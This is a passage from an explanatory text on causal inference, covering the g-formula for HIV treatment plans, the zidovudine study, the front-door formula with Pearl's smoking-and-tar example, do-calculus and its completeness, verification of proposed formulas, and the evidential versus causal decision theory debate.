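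We can choose values for U that reproduce the table exactly. Suppose half the patients have severe damage and a mean outcome of 20, and the other half have mild damage and a mean outcome of 100. Without early treatment, the count is low in 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. With early treatment, these figures fall to 70% and 30%.

The g-formula gives the right answer although nobody has measured U. If we include U in the graph, the truncated factorisation for the two treatments is

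P(u) P(l|a₀, u) P(y|a₀, l, a₁, u)

Because a coin toss decides early treatment, P(u) = P(u|a₀), and the first two factors multiply to P(l|a₀) P(u|a₀, l). Late treatment depends on U only through the count, so P(u|a₀, l) = P(u|a₀, l, a₁). Summing over u then gives P(l|a₀) P(y|a₀, l, a₁), which contains only measured variables.

The same shortcut fails for an intervention on the count. Artificially raising every untreated patient's count would leave the mean outcome at 60, because the count does not affect health in this graph. A reader using the table might wrongly predict 84.

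### Why simpler comparisons find harm

The 9,600 patients treated both times have a mean outcome of 54.7, and the 4,800 never treated have a mean of 68. A simple comparison of these means gives a difference of −13.3, which suggests that treatment is harmful.

This comparison is confounded because late treatment went mainly to patients with low counts. Half of all patients with early treatment had a low count, but two thirds of those who also had late treatment did. Three quarters of the patients without early treatment had a low count, but only half of those who also went without late treatment did. The comparison weights the outcomes by P(l|a₀, a₁) instead of P(l|a₀).

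Comparing patients with the same count still makes treatment look harmful. Among patients with a high count, the mean is 76 for those always treated and 84 for those never treated. Among patients with a low count, the means are 44 and 52. The difference is −8 in both groups, so any weighted average of the two is also −8, although the true effect is zero.

This time the error comes from conditioning on a common effect. Early treatment and immune damage both influence the count, so comparing patients with the same count opens the path A₀ → L₁ ← U → Y. A patient whose count is low despite early treatment probably has severe damage. With the values of U above, 70% of treated patients with low counts have severe damage, compared with 60% of untreated patients; among patients with high counts, 30% and 20% do. Severe damage lowers the mean outcome by 80 points, so the difference of 10 percentage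 points in how common it is accounts for the whole −8.

We can also see the error by following the patients whose count changes. Suppose early treatment never lowers a count and moves a quarter of all patients, whose mean outcome is 68, from the low group to the high group. This move lowers the mean of the low group from 52 to 44 and the mean of the high group from 84 to 76, although nobody's health has changed.

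The 44 and the 52 are both correct forecasts for patients who turn out to have a low count under the respective plans. The difference between them is not an effect of treatment, because the plans leave different patients with low counts.

No single set of adjustment variables works for both treatments. The back-door criterion requires adjusting for the count to estimate the effect of late treatment, but forbids it for early treatment, because the count is a descendant of early treatment. An ordinary regression that includes the count has the same problem, however well it fits the data. The g-formula uses the count to compare patients with and without late treatment, then averages over the counts that each early treatment produces. Inverse probability weighting, with the probabilities of both treatments multiplied together, also gives 60 for every plan.

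Doctors may also consider early treatment when deciding on late treatment, which adds an arrow A₀ → A₁. Adjusting for the count alone then opens the path A₁ ← A₀ → L₁ ← U → Y, so even an analyst who cares only about late treatment must also adjust for early treatment. Hernán and Robins warn that this makes accurate treatment records important. If patients misremember their early treatment, adjusting for what they report leaves the path partly open, and late treatment can appear to have an effect when it has none.

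### Combining interventions

A plan for several treatments can be built up one intervention at a time. Makhija, whose theorem relates deleting arrows to replacing equations, also proves how successive interventions combine:

- If two interventions set different variables, their order makes no difference.
- If both set the same variable, the later value replaces the earlier one.

Applying do(A₀ = 1) and then do(A₁ = 0) gives the same model as applying them in reverse order, or as the joint intervention do(A₀ = 1, A₁ = 0). But do(A₁ = 0) followed by do(A₁ = 1) is equivalent to do(A₁ = 1) alone. Any longer sequence is equivalent to one intervention that sets each variable in the sequence to its last assigned value. The proof consists of checking that the remaining arrows and the equations are the same, which means the models are identical and don't just produce the same outcomes.

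"Later" here refers to the order in which we edit the model. Treatment in the first month (A₀) and treatment in the second (A₁) are separate variables, so a patient who takes the drug in the first month and stops in the second has not replaced one value with another. The graph represents the order of events in the patient's life, and editing A₁ before A₀ does not change that order.

Because order makes no difference, the method used to count the garden's 81 distributions works for any number of variables. With n binary variables, there are 3ⁿ regimes, including the one that sets nothing. Three variables have 27 regimes, of which one sets no variables, six set one, twelve set two and eight set all three.

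*A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) calculates how many fewer probabilities we need in this case if we have a causal graph. Three binary variables need seven probabilities when nobody intervenes. Without a causal graph, we would need 30 more to describe the interventions that set one or two variables. Six interventions set one variable, and each needs three probabilities because two variables are left free. Twelve interventions set two variables, and each needs one probability.

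The reduction grows quickly with the number of variables. Describing every regime separately takes 4ⁿ − 3ⁿ probabilities for n variables. For ten variables that is 989,527, while the factorisation needs at most 1,023. *Bayesian estimation of causal effects from observational categorical data* (2025) describes how an analyst can estimate the complete model once, then obtain each effect by summing the appropriate truncated factorisation over the variables that are not of interest.

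The figure of 3ⁿ depends on the graph including every common cause. If immune damage is unmeasured, the HIV table gives correct answers for the 3² = 9 regimes that involve only the two treatments, but not for regimes that set the count.

### Treating only patients with a low count

Doctors rarely fix a whole course of treatment in advance. A more realistic plan is to give late treatment only if the count is low, which Hernán and Robins call a dynamic strategy. As with the guideline for hormone therapy, we replace the old factor for A₁ with a new one, which here makes A₁ equal to L₁. The mean outcome without early treatment is then

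P(L₁ = 0|A₀ = 0) × 84 + P(L₁ = 1|A₀ = 0) × 52 = 60

where 84 is the mean for patients with a high count and no late treatment, and 52 is the mean for patients with a low count and late treatment. The result is again 60 because treatment has no effect in this trial.

To see how plans can differ, suppose that late treatment raised the outcome by 8 points in patients with low counts and lowered it by 4 points in patients with high counts, through side effects. The mean outcomes would be:

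| Who receives late treatment | Without early treatment | With early treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 60 |
| Everybody | 65 | 62 |
| Patients with a low count | 66 | 64 |
| 40% of those with a high count, 80% of those with a low one | 64.4 | 62.4 |

The best plan is to wait and treat only patients whose count is low. In the bottom row, we set only early treatment and leave the second decision to the trial's lottery, and early treatment lowers the mean by 2 points. It lowers the mean by 3 points if everybody has late treatment, and makes no difference if nobody does. We therefore can't state the effect of early treatment without specifying how late treatment is assigned.

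Averaging the outcomes of only those patients who happened to follow a rule can give the wrong answer. In the original trial, 2,400 patients with high counts and 9,600 with low counts followed the rule of no early treatment, and late treatment only if the count was low. Their mean outcome is 58.4 instead of the correct 60, because 80% of patients with low counts followed the rule but only 60% of those with high counts did. Assigning late treatment regardless of count might not fix this. If 30% of all patients received it, 70% of those with high counts and 30% of those with low counts would follow the rule. The two groups would follow it equally often only if the chance of late treatment were one half.

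On the other hand, a rule may need less data than a fixed plan, because positivity has to hold only for the histories that the plan being evaluated can produce. If doctors always treated patients with low counts, an analyst could not evaluate the plan of never treating, but could still evaluate the rule.

Rules that respond to the measured count can also require stronger assumptions than fixed plans. Suppose an unrecorded clinic visit influences both early treatment and the count. Hernán and Robins show that the g-formula can still be correct for fixed plans, as long as the count itself does not affect the outcome. It is not correct for rules that respond to the count, because P(l|a₀) is no longer the distribution of counts that the early treatment would produce, so it can't be used to calculate how many patients the rule would treat.

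In *A journey in causal inference*, Sterne describes how researchers use real patient records to compare such rules. One rule is to start treatment within three months of the CD4 count falling below 500 cells per cubic millimetre, and another is to wait until it falls below 350. A patient who starts treatment after their count drops from 540 to 450 has followed the first rule and broken the second. If the count drops from 540 to 300 before treatment starts, the patient has followed both. Each patient therefore contributes data to every rule until they break it, and the analyst uses inverse probability weighting to correct for this dropout.

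Sterne reports that the HIV-CAUSAL Collaboration used this approach in 2011 and found that starting treatment at a count of 500 was better than starting at 450 for avoiding AIDS or death. The results for death alone were similar for all thresholds between 300 and 500.

### The zidovudine study

Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000) applied these ideas to zidovudine, one of the early HIV drugs, in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*. They followed 2,178 HIV-positive men from four American metropolitan areas who attended a clinic every six months. None had AIDS or was taking HIV drugs at the start. Over a median of 69 months, 1,296 of the men started zidovudine and 750 died.

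| Analysis | Death rate with zidovudine relative to without (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 (3.0 to 4.3) |
| Ordinary adjustment for health at the start | 2.3 (1.9 to 2.8) |
| Ordinary adjustment for health at the start and latest measurements | 0.4 (0.3 to 0.5) |
| Marginal structural model | 0.7 (0.6 to 1.0) |

Doctors gave zidovudine to the sicker men, so a raw comparison of treated and untreated men makes the drug look dangerous. Adjusting for health at the start of the study removes only part of this confounding, because men often began treatment after their health had declined.

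Adding the latest measurements to an ordinary regression repeats the mistake that produced the −8. Hernán, Brumback and Robins give the red blood cell count as an example. Zidovudine can lower the count by causing anaemia. A poor supply of bone marrow stem cells can also lower it, and can raise the risk of death. Among men with low counts, those on zidovudine may have them because of the drug, while the others are more likely to have a poor supply of stem cells. Comparing the two groups would therefore make the drug look more protective than it is. In the 32,000-patient trial, the same error made treatment look harmful because treatment improved the measurement that the analyst held fixed.

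A marginal structural model describes how the outcome would depend on treatment if investigators set the treatment for everyone. To fit it, Hernán, Brumback and Robins estimated each man's probability of having his own treatment history, month by month, given his earlier health and treatment. They then weighted each man by the inverse of this probability. Some histories were so unusual that a single man would have had a weight of 500 after two years. Multiplying each weight by the probability of the same history given only health at the start narrowed the range to 0.14–6.67. A second set of weights corrected for men who left the study. Using both sets amounts to estimating the effect of a joint intervention that sets treatment and prevents anyone from leaving.

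When there are only a few possible histories, weighting and the g-formula give identical answers. This study had 143,194 person-months of observations and many measurements, so the analysts needed statistical models for the probabilities. Richardson and Rotnitzky explain that modelling each factor of the g-formula can lead an analyst to find an effect where none exists. This problem, called the null paradox, motivated Robins to develop marginal structural models and related methods.

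The estimate of 0.7 suggests that zidovudine reduced deaths, but the upper end of the interval is close to no effect. The estimate also depends on the study having recorded everything that influenced both treatment and survival. No one can confirm this from the data, and Hernán, Brumback and Robins acknowledge that it is never exactly true. If doctors noticed signs of illness that the study did not record, and treated the men who had them sooner, the drug was probably more effective than estimated. The analysis also assumed that men stayed on zidovudine once they started, and that their risk depended only on whether they were currently taking it.

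Sterne says HIV became a standard example for these methods because the CD4 count strongly influences both treatment and survival, which makes the confounding severe, and because the HIV studies recorded the count unusually well.

### Four causal models that give the same formula

So far we have used the g-formula to predict the average outcome in a population. We can also interpret it in terms of individuals, where each patient has an outcome Y(a₀, a₁) for every combination of treatments. We can observe only the outcome under the treatments the patient received, and the others are counterfactual. The g-formula gives the distribution of Y(a₀, a₁) over all patients.

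Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, compare four causal models that differ in what they assume about such outcomes:

- The agnostic model of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines does not assume that counterfactual outcomes exist. It assumes only that the truncated factorisation correctly predicts interventions.
- The minimal counterfactual model, which Robins and Richardson introduce, assumes that they exist and adds just enough independence between them to derive the formula.
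- Robins's 1986 model assumes slightly more independence, but is equivalent to the minimal model if all variables are binary.
- Pearl's structural equations with independent disturbances also assume independence between outcomes that could never occur together, such as a person's blood pressure as a non-smoker and the same person's risk of a heart attack as a smoker.

All four models give the truncated factorisation for any set of variables, and its extension to interventions that follow a rule or assign values at random. Someone can therefore choose between plans for HIV treatment without choosing between the models. *An Efficient Algorithm for Computing Interventional Distributions in Latent Variable Causal Models* (2012) notes that its definition of a causal model is compatible with any of the frameworks in use, so its results are too.

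The models disagree about quantities that combine a person's outcomes under different treatments. Robins and Richardson use a trial in which X is smoking, Z is high blood pressure and Y is a heart attack, with arrows X → Z, Z → Y and X → Y. The pure direct effect is the effect that smoking would have if each person's blood pressure stayed as it would be without smoking. Pearl's model implies that the risk of a heart attack would then be

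∑ P(Y = 1|X = 1, z) P(z|X = 0)

Robins's model and the minimal model do not determine this risk, and the agnostic model does not even define it.

An example shows why experiments on smoking and blood pressure can't settle the question. Suppose that nobody has a heart attack without smoking, and that half of people have high blood pressure whether everyone smokes or nobody does. Suppose also that people fall into two groups of equal size. When they smoke, people in the first group have a heart attack if their blood pressure is high but not if it is normal, and the reverse is true in the second group. People's blood pressure when they smoke is unrelated to which group they are in. Any experiment that makes everyone smoke will then find heart attacks in half of them, whether or not it also sets their blood pressure.

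Suppose every smoker had the blood pressure they would have had as a non-smoker. Everyone would have a heart attack if that pressure were high in exactly the people for whom high pressure is dangerous, and nobody would if it were high in exactly the other half. Both possibilities agree with every experiment on the three variables, because we cannot observe the same person both smoking and not smoking from the same starting state. Pearl's model gives a risk of one half because it assumes that blood pressure without smoking is unrelated to whether high pressure is dangerous for that person.

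Critics argue that a theory should not make predictions that nobody can test. Robins and Richardson point out that many experiments on the graph's own variables are also infeasible or unethical, so testable and untestable predictions are harder to separate than they seem. They also show that a more detailed graph can sometimes make the pure direct effect testable. In an example based on Pearl's, nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, while the other substances in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. The pure direct effect of smoking is then the effect of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes.

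The larger graph replaces the arrows out of smoking with two routes, one through nicotine to blood pressure and one through the other substances to heart attacks. All four models now give the sum above as the risk from nicotine-free cigarettes, even though nobody in the data has smoked one. This is possible because the data on smokers show what the other substances do at each level of blood pressure, and the data on non-smokers show blood pressure without nicotine. Once such cigarettes existed, a randomised trial could check the prediction.

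## Smoking, tar and cancer: predicting an intervention when a common cause is unmeasured

In the 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that genes might explain why smokers get lung cancer more often than other people. If one genotype makes people both crave nicotine and develop cancer, smoking and cancer will be correlated even if smoking is harmless. Researchers could not randomly assign people to smoke for decades. They also could not adjust for the genotype, smoking's parent in the causal graph, because they could not measure it.

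Let X be smoking, Y lung cancer and U the genotype, with arrows U → X, U → Y and X → Y. Deleting the factor P(x|u) from the joint distribution gives

P(y|do(x)) = ∑ P(u) P(y|x, u)

where the sum runs over the genotypes. The formula is correct, but records of smoking and cancer contain neither of its factors.

### Identification

An interventional distribution is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the observed variables together determine it. Identifying it means expressing it in terms of the observed distribution alone, as the adjustment formula did for the kidney operations and the g-formula did for HIV treatment.

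In his 1995 paper, Pearl calls an intervention's effect identifiable only if it has a unique value for every distribution that fits the graph and gives each combination of observed values a non-zero chance. To prove that an effect is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models with the same graph that give the same distribution of observed variables but predict different effects of the intervention.

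Suppose half the population smokes, and 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer. Both of these models fit:

| | Model A: the genotype is harmless | Model B: smoking is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| People with the genotype | 50% | 50% |
| Smokers among those with it | 80% | 80% |
| Smokers among those without it | 20% | 20% |
| Who gets cancer | 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, whatever their genotype | everyone with the genotype and nobody else |
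| Cancer among observed smokers | 80% | 80% |
| Cancer among observed non-smokers | 20% | 20% |
| Cancer if everybody smokes | 80% | 50% |
| Cancer if nobody smokes | 20% | 50% |

In each model, one arrow into cancer has no effect, but the example doesn't depend on that. The models share the first three rows, so we can average their cancer risks in any proportion and still fit the records. In an average with 90% of the weight on model A, every arrow has an effect, and the prediction is that 77% would get cancer if everybody smoked.

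The records do narrow the possibilities. If everybody smoked, the half who already smoke would still have a cancer rate of 80%, which contributes 40 percentage points to the overall rate. The other half could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points, so the overall rate must lie between 40% and 90%. By the same reasoning, it must lie between 10% and 60% if nobody smoked. Smoking could therefore raise the cancer rate by as much as 80 points or lower it by as much as 20, and a larger survey would not narrow this range.

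Pearl uses the term "bow" for an arrow from X to Y combined with a hidden common cause of both. If X and Y form a bow, the effect of X on Y is not identifiable from the graph alone, whatever other variables the graph includes. The analyst has to make further assumptions. For example, the price of cigarettes might influence smoking and have no other connection with cancer. Suppose a price rise lowers average consumption by two cigarettes a day and the cancer rate by one percentage point. If every daily cigarette adds the same amount to everyone's risk, each adds half a percentage point. Without this assumption, price data usually give only a range for the effect. A randomised trial in which some participants ignore their assignment, like the hormone trial, has the same problem.

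### The front-door formula

Pearl (1993), in *Mediating Instrumental Variables*, proposed to measure something on the route from the treatment to the outcome. Let Z record whether a person has heavy tar deposits in the lungs. The new graph has arrows U → X → Z → Y and U → Y, so smoking influences cancer only through tar, and the genotype influences tar only through smoking. The joint distribution is

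P(u) P(x|u) P(z|x) P(y|z, u)

Setting smoking removes P(x|u). Adding up the rest over u and z gives

P(y|do(x)) = ∑ P(z|x) ∑ P(y|z, u) P(u)

with the outer sum over z and the inner sum over u. The records give P(z|x) directly, so only the inner sum still contains the genotype. We can remove the genotype in four steps.

First, split the population into smokers and non-smokers. Write x′ for a person's own smoking status, to distinguish it from the value x that the intervention sets. Since P(u) = ∑ P(u|x′) P(x′), the inner sum becomes

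∑ P(y|z, u) P(u|x′) P(x′), taken over u and x′

Second, U is independent of Z given X. One path between them runs through smoking, which we condition on, and the other meets two arrows at cancer, which we don't. We can therefore replace P(u|x′) with P(u|x′, z):

∑ P(y|z, u) P(u|x′, z) P(x′)

Third, Y is independent of X given Z and U, because tar blocks one path between smoking and cancer and the genotype blocks the other. We can therefore add x′ to the first factor:

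∑ P(y|x′, z, u) P(u|x′, z) P(x′)

Fourth, add up over u. By the ordinary rules of probability, the first two factors combine into P(y|x′, z), which contains only observed variables. Putting the result back gives the front-door formula:

P(y|do(x)) = ∑ P(z|x) ∑ P(y|x′, z) P(x′)

The inner sum, over x′, gives the effect of tar on cancer, P(y|do(z)), by adjusting for smoking. This works because smoking blocks the back-door path tar ← smoking ← genotype → cancer. The outer sum, over z, then averages that effect over the tar levels that smoking or not smoking would produce.

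Pearl's general condition, the front-door criterion, allows Z to be a set of variables and requires that Z intercept every directed path from X to Y, that no back-door path from X to Z be open, and that X block every back-door path from Z to Y. Statisticians often warn against adjusting for a consequence of the treatment, for the reasons shown in the fever and CD4 count examples. The front-door formula can use such a consequence safely because it estimates the effect of X on Z and the effect of Z on Y separately.

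### Pearl's invented data

Pearl made up a set of numbers to show how far seeing and doing can differ here. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Causal Inference* reprints them from section 3.3 of Pearl's textbook *Causality*:

| | Share of population | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers without tar | 47.5% | 10% |
| Smokers without tar | 2.5% | 90% |
| Non-smokers with tar | 2.5% | 5% |
| Smokers with tar | 47.5% | 85% |

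Half the people smoke, and 95% of smokers but only 5% of non-smokers have tar. The observed cancer rates are

smokers: 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.8525

non-smokers: 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.0975

For the interventions, we first need the effect of tar, giving smokers and non-smokers their ordinary weights of one half:

everybody with tar: 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.45

everybody without tar: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.50

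We then weight these by how often each choice leads to tar:

everybody smokes: 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.4525

nobody smokes: 0.05 × 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.4975

In this invented example, observed smokers get cancer almost nine times as often as non-smokers, yet the cancer rate would be 4.5 points lower if everybody were made to smoke than if nobody were allowed to. This is because tar protects against cancer here, and smoking raises the chance of having tar by 90 points. Tar reduces the cancer rate by 5 points in both groups, from 90% to 85% among smokers and from 10% to 5% among non-smokers. Multiplying 90% by 5 points gives the 4.5-point reduction. Tar looks harmful in the raw figures, with cancer in 81% of people who have it and 14% of people who don't, because most people with tar are smokers.

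We can check the result by inventing a genotype that produces the table. Suppose half the population has it, and 17 in 18 of these people smoke, compared with 1 in 18 of the others. With the genotype, the cancer rate is 95% without tar and 90% with it. Without the genotype, the rates are 5% and 0%. These numbers reproduce all four rows. Applying the truncated factorisation to the full graph, including the genotype, gives a cancer rate of 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45 with tar and 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50 without it, as before.

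The estimate depends heavily on the two small groups, smokers without tar and non-smokers with it, which would each contain about 25 people in a survey of 1,000. The estimated effect of −4.5 points would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so smoking could easily appear harmful in the survey. If either group were empty, positivity would fail.

### Doubts about real smoking

Pearl says the data are unrealistic and were designed to support the genotype theory. He would expect real studies to find more cancer among people with tar in their lungs, whether or not they smoke. But more realistic data would not make the graph correct, and its omission of several arrows is questionable.

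The most important assumption is that smoking causes cancer only through tar. In the invented data, smokers have a cancer rate 80 percentage points higher than non-smokers with the same tar status. Under the front-door formula, this whole difference is due to the genotype, because the graph contains no other explanation for it. If we remove the genotype and add an arrow from smoking directly to cancer, the new graph fits the same table exactly. Under the new graph, the cancer rate would be 85.25% if everybody were made to smoke and 9.75% if nobody were allowed to.

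Cigarette smoke also contains carcinogenic gases, so a direct arrow from smoking to cancer is plausible. A yes-or-no measure of tar creates a similar problem even if smoking causes cancer only through tar. Heavy smokers probably have more tar than light smokers or non-smokers in the same category, so smoking would still be informative about cancer after we condition on Z.

The genotype might also influence tar directly, for instance by affecting how quickly the lungs clear deposits. *If correlation doesn’t imply causation, then what does?* calls such an influence highly unlikely, but a gene that affects cravings could also affect how deeply people inhale. The assumption that the genotype does not directly affect tar therefore needs evidence from biology.

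Pollution is harder to dismiss. The formula requires some non-smokers with tar, and Pearl suggests that they could get it from pollutants in the environment. But if those pollutants also cause cancer other than through tar, they open the path tar ← pollution → cancer, which adjusting for smoking does not block, and the estimate of tar's effect would be biased. An analyst would need to measure pollution and adjust for it, or find a source of tar with no other connection to cancer. A further question is whether anyone could set tar independently of its source.

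### The three rules of do-calculus

Eliminating a hidden variable by algebra becomes laborious in larger graphs. Do-calculus, which Pearl introduced in the 1995 paper, replaces the algebra with three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. An analyst checks whether a rule applies by deleting some arrows from the graph and looking for open paths. If applying the rules removes every do, the result is an identifying formula.

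Let X, Y, Z and W be separate sets of variables in the graph G. G(X̄) is the graph without the arrows into X, and G(Z̲) is the graph without the arrows out of Z. The expression Y ⊥ Z | X, W means that X and W together block every path between Y and Z.

Rule 1 permits us to drop an observation:

P(y|do(x), z, w) = P(y|do(x), w) if (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) in G(X̄)

This is the usual test for independence, applied to the graph after the intervention. In the garden example, once someone has turned the sprinkler on and we know whether it rained, knowing the state of the sky doesn't help us predict whether the grass is wet.

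Rule 2 permits us to exchange an action for an observation:

P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), z, w) if (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) in G(X̄, Z̲)

Deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only the back-door paths from Z to Y. If those paths are blocked, observing a value of Z and setting Z to that value give the same probabilities for Y, as they did for the sprinkler and the grass when the sky condition was held fixed.

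Rule 3 permits us to drop an action altogether:

P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), w) if (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) in G(X̄, Z̄(W))

Here Z(W) is the set of variables in Z that are not ancestors of W in G(X̄), and we delete only the arrows into those variables. In the simplest case, the rule lets us ignore the act of turning on the sprinkler when predicting rain, because it does not affect the weather.

The exception for ancestors of W is needed because intervening on an ancestor can change what W indicates about the outcome. Suppose that smoking is harmless, that a genotype causes both smoking and cancer, and that smoking stains the fingers. Stained fingers are normally a sign of the genotype, and so of a higher risk of cancer. But if an experimenter makes someone smoke, the stains reveal nothing about that person's genotype. We therefore can't drop do(smoking) from P(cancer|do(smoking), stains), even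 though smoking has no effect on cancer.

Neither rule 2 nor rule 3 applies directly to P(y|do(x)) in the smoking graph. Rule 2 fails because the path through the genotype is open, and rule 3 fails because smoking can affect cancer through tar. Freni, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions*, set out a derivation of the front-door formula in seven steps:

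1. Split the expression by tar: P(y|do(x)) = ∑ P(y|do(x), z) P(z|do(x)).
2. By rule 2, replace P(z|do(x)) with P(z|x).
3. By rule 2, replace P(y|do(x), z) with P(y|do(x), do(z)).
4. By rule 3, drop do(x), which leaves P(y|do(z)).
5. Split this by smoking: P(y|do(z)) = ∑ P(y|do(z), x′) P(x′|do(z)).
6. By rule 3, replace P(x′|do(z)) with P(x′).
7. By rule 2, replace P(y|do(z), x′) with P(y|z, x′).

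The third step adds a do instead of removing one. This is useful because smoking no longer influences cancer once an intervention has fixed the tar, so the fourth step can discard it. The genotype appears only in the graphs used to check the rules, not in any of the seven expressions.

The rules also cover graphs that satisfy neither the back-door nor the front-door criterion. In Pearl's opening example, from the statistician William Cochran, farmers fumigate soil to kill eelworms and so grow more oats. They choose which plots to treat based partly on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured. That population also affects the number of birds that eat eelworms later in the season, and the fumigant may affect the oats directly.

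The treatment's effect on the harvest is still identifiable if the investigator counts the eelworms before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season. A hidden common cause of the second count and the harvest would not change the formula, but a hidden common cause of the last count and the harvest would make the effect unidentifiable.

### Completeness

In 1995, Pearl did not know whether the three rules were enough to derive every identifiable effect. In 2006, Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta, and separately Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, proved that they are. So if the rules and ordinary probability cannot remove the do from an expression, no other method can identify the effect it describes from the same graph and observed variables.

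*An Efficient Algorithm for Computing Interventional Distributions in Latent Variable Causal Models* describes the ID algorithm, so an analyst doesn't have to search for the sequence by hand. The algorithm splits the problem into smaller ones according to which variables share hidden causes. It always stops, and returns either a formula or a structure called a hedge, which proves that no formula exists. Roughly, a hedge consists of two groups of variables, one inside the other. Hidden common causes link the variables within each group, both groups lead to the outcome, and only the larger one contains the treatment. For the graph with just smoking, cancer and the genotype, the groups are {cancer} and {smoking, cancer}.

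Adding an arrow or a hidden common cause to a graph only weakens its assumptions, so it can never make an unidentifiable effect identifiable. Such an effect can become identifiable when another variable on the path between treatment and outcome is measured, as happened with tar.

The rules are complete when the graph is our only assumption. If we also assume linear equations or other restrictions, we may be able to identify an effect that the rules alone would not identify. Completeness also assumes that we know the observed distribution exactly, so a correct formula can still give a poor estimate when the data include only 25 smokers without tar.

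### Checking a formula that somebody else proposes

The ID algorithm finds one correct formula, but there may be others. An analyst may have a formula from a colleague, a computer program or an earlier version of the graph, or may prefer one that is easier to estimate. Freni and colleagues use the term "verification" for the problem of deciding whether such a formula is correct, and show that a complete identification method does not solve it.

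The example has two graphs. In both, the treatment affects the outcome through a measured intermediate variable, as smoking affects cancer through tar. A fourth measured variable, C, is a common cause of treatment and outcome in the first graph and a common effect of them in the second. With smoking and cancer, C might be a genotype in the first graph and visits to a chest clinic in the second.

| Proposed formula | C is a common cause | C is a common effect |
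|---|---|---|
| Adjust for C | correct; the ID algorithm returns it | wrong |
| Use the raw rates | wrong | correct; the ID algorithm returns it |
| Front-door formula | correct | correct |

The front-door formula is correct for both graphs, but the algorithm doesn't return it for either. It would therefore be a mistake to reject a formula just because it differs from the algorithm's answer.

Searching for a do-calculus derivation may also fail to show whether a proposed formula is correct. A computer can list all possible derivations in order of length, so it will eventually find one that leads to the formula if one exists. If none exists, the search may never end, because a derivation can always be made longer with steps that cancel out. Freni and colleagues know of no procedure that stops with the right answer for every formula. They suspect that none may exist, but have not proved it.

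They therefore look for counterexamples. Their program chooses random numbers for a model that fits the graph, calculates the true effect of the intervention, and compares it with the formula's result. In one example, C is a common effect, and each variable equals the sum of its parents plus random noise. Setting the treatment to 1 gives the outcome a mean of 1, but adjusting for C gives −1/3, which is enough to reject that formula.

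Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a wrong formula can give the right answer by accident. For example, the raw cancer rates would be correct in a model where the genotype happened to have no effect. Freni and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normally distributed noise and some other families, such accidents have probability zero if the program draws its numbers from a continuous range and calculates exactly. They recommend drawing large whole numbers and using exact arithmetic, because real computers round their results. This method leaves a small chance of accepting a wrong formula. A formula that passes could also be correct for linear models and wrong for others.

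Freni and colleagues then test the front-door formula with every possible set of intermediate variables. In one graph, they find sets that violate Pearl's front-door criterion but still give the correct effect, and they prove that these sets do so in all models. The criterion is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the formula to be correct.

### Is a smoker's choice evidence or an intervention?

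A smoker in Pearl's invented world has not yet built up any tar and is deciding whether to quit. The interventional cancer rates favour smoking, at 45.25% if everyone smoked and 49.75% if nobody did. The observed rates, 85.25% for smokers and 9.75% for non-smokers, seem to give a strong reason to quit.

Philosophers have long argued over such cases, in which an act is a sign of an outcome that it does not cause. These cases are called Newcomb-like problems, after a puzzle in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice and already placed money in boxes based on that prediction. Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probabilities to recommend the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects.

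*Conditioning and Intervening* (Glymour and Meek, 1994) argues that much of this debate is misplaced, because the two sides disagree about whether to condition on the event that a person doesn't smoke or on an action to bring that about. The regime indicator F marks the same distinction between finding a woman on hormones and putting her on them. On this account, a smoker who regards quitting as an intervention should use the interventional distribution, and can do so by ordinary conditioning on the action. Hitchcock (2016) draws one lesson from the paper, that causal decision theory should be understood in terms of interventions, and extends the approach to decisions involving crystal balls and time travellers.

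Evidential decision theorists have a reply, often called the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. The genotype influences smoking by producing a craving, and a smoker deciding whether to smoke already knows about the craving. Among people with the same craving, the decision to smoke is no further evidence of the genotype, so evidential decision theory gives the same advice as causal decision theory without special notation for actions.

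Pearl's numbers illustrate the point if we treat being a smoker as the sign of the craving. The 9.75% rate comes from people who mostly never had it, so it is the wrong forecast for a smoker who quits. Tar would still have the effect it has among smokers, which gives

continuing: 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.8525

quitting: 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.8975

The smoker's risk is high either way, because most smokers have the genotype. The interventional rates of about 45% and 50% are too low for this person because they are averages over the whole population. The difference is 4.5 points in both calculations, so in the invented world the advice is still to smoke.

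The defence fails if the genotype also influences the decision in a way that the smoker can't notice. Suppose smoking is harmless, and consider 1,000 smokers with the same craving, half of whom have the genotype. Cancer will develop in 90% of those with the genotype and none of the others. If 20% of the smokers with the genotype and 60% of the others decide to quit, the quitters include 100 people with the genotype and 300 without it. Cancer will occur in 22.5% of those who quit and 60% of those who continue. If a law made all 1,000 quit, the rate would be 45%, the same as if they had all continued.

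Conditioning on the action doesn't remove the disagreement here, because the action depends on the genotype. The graph's arrow from U to F violates the assumption that F makes no difference to the mix of people. An insurer who learns only that somebody has quit should use the 22.5%. Quitting can't change the smoker's genotype, so a causal decision theorist sees no reason to quit. But an evidential decision theorist who accepts these numbers still counts quitting as good news. The do-operator gives the effect of quitting, but it can't show that a rational person should care only about effects.

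## Obesity and cholesterol: variables that can be set in more than one way

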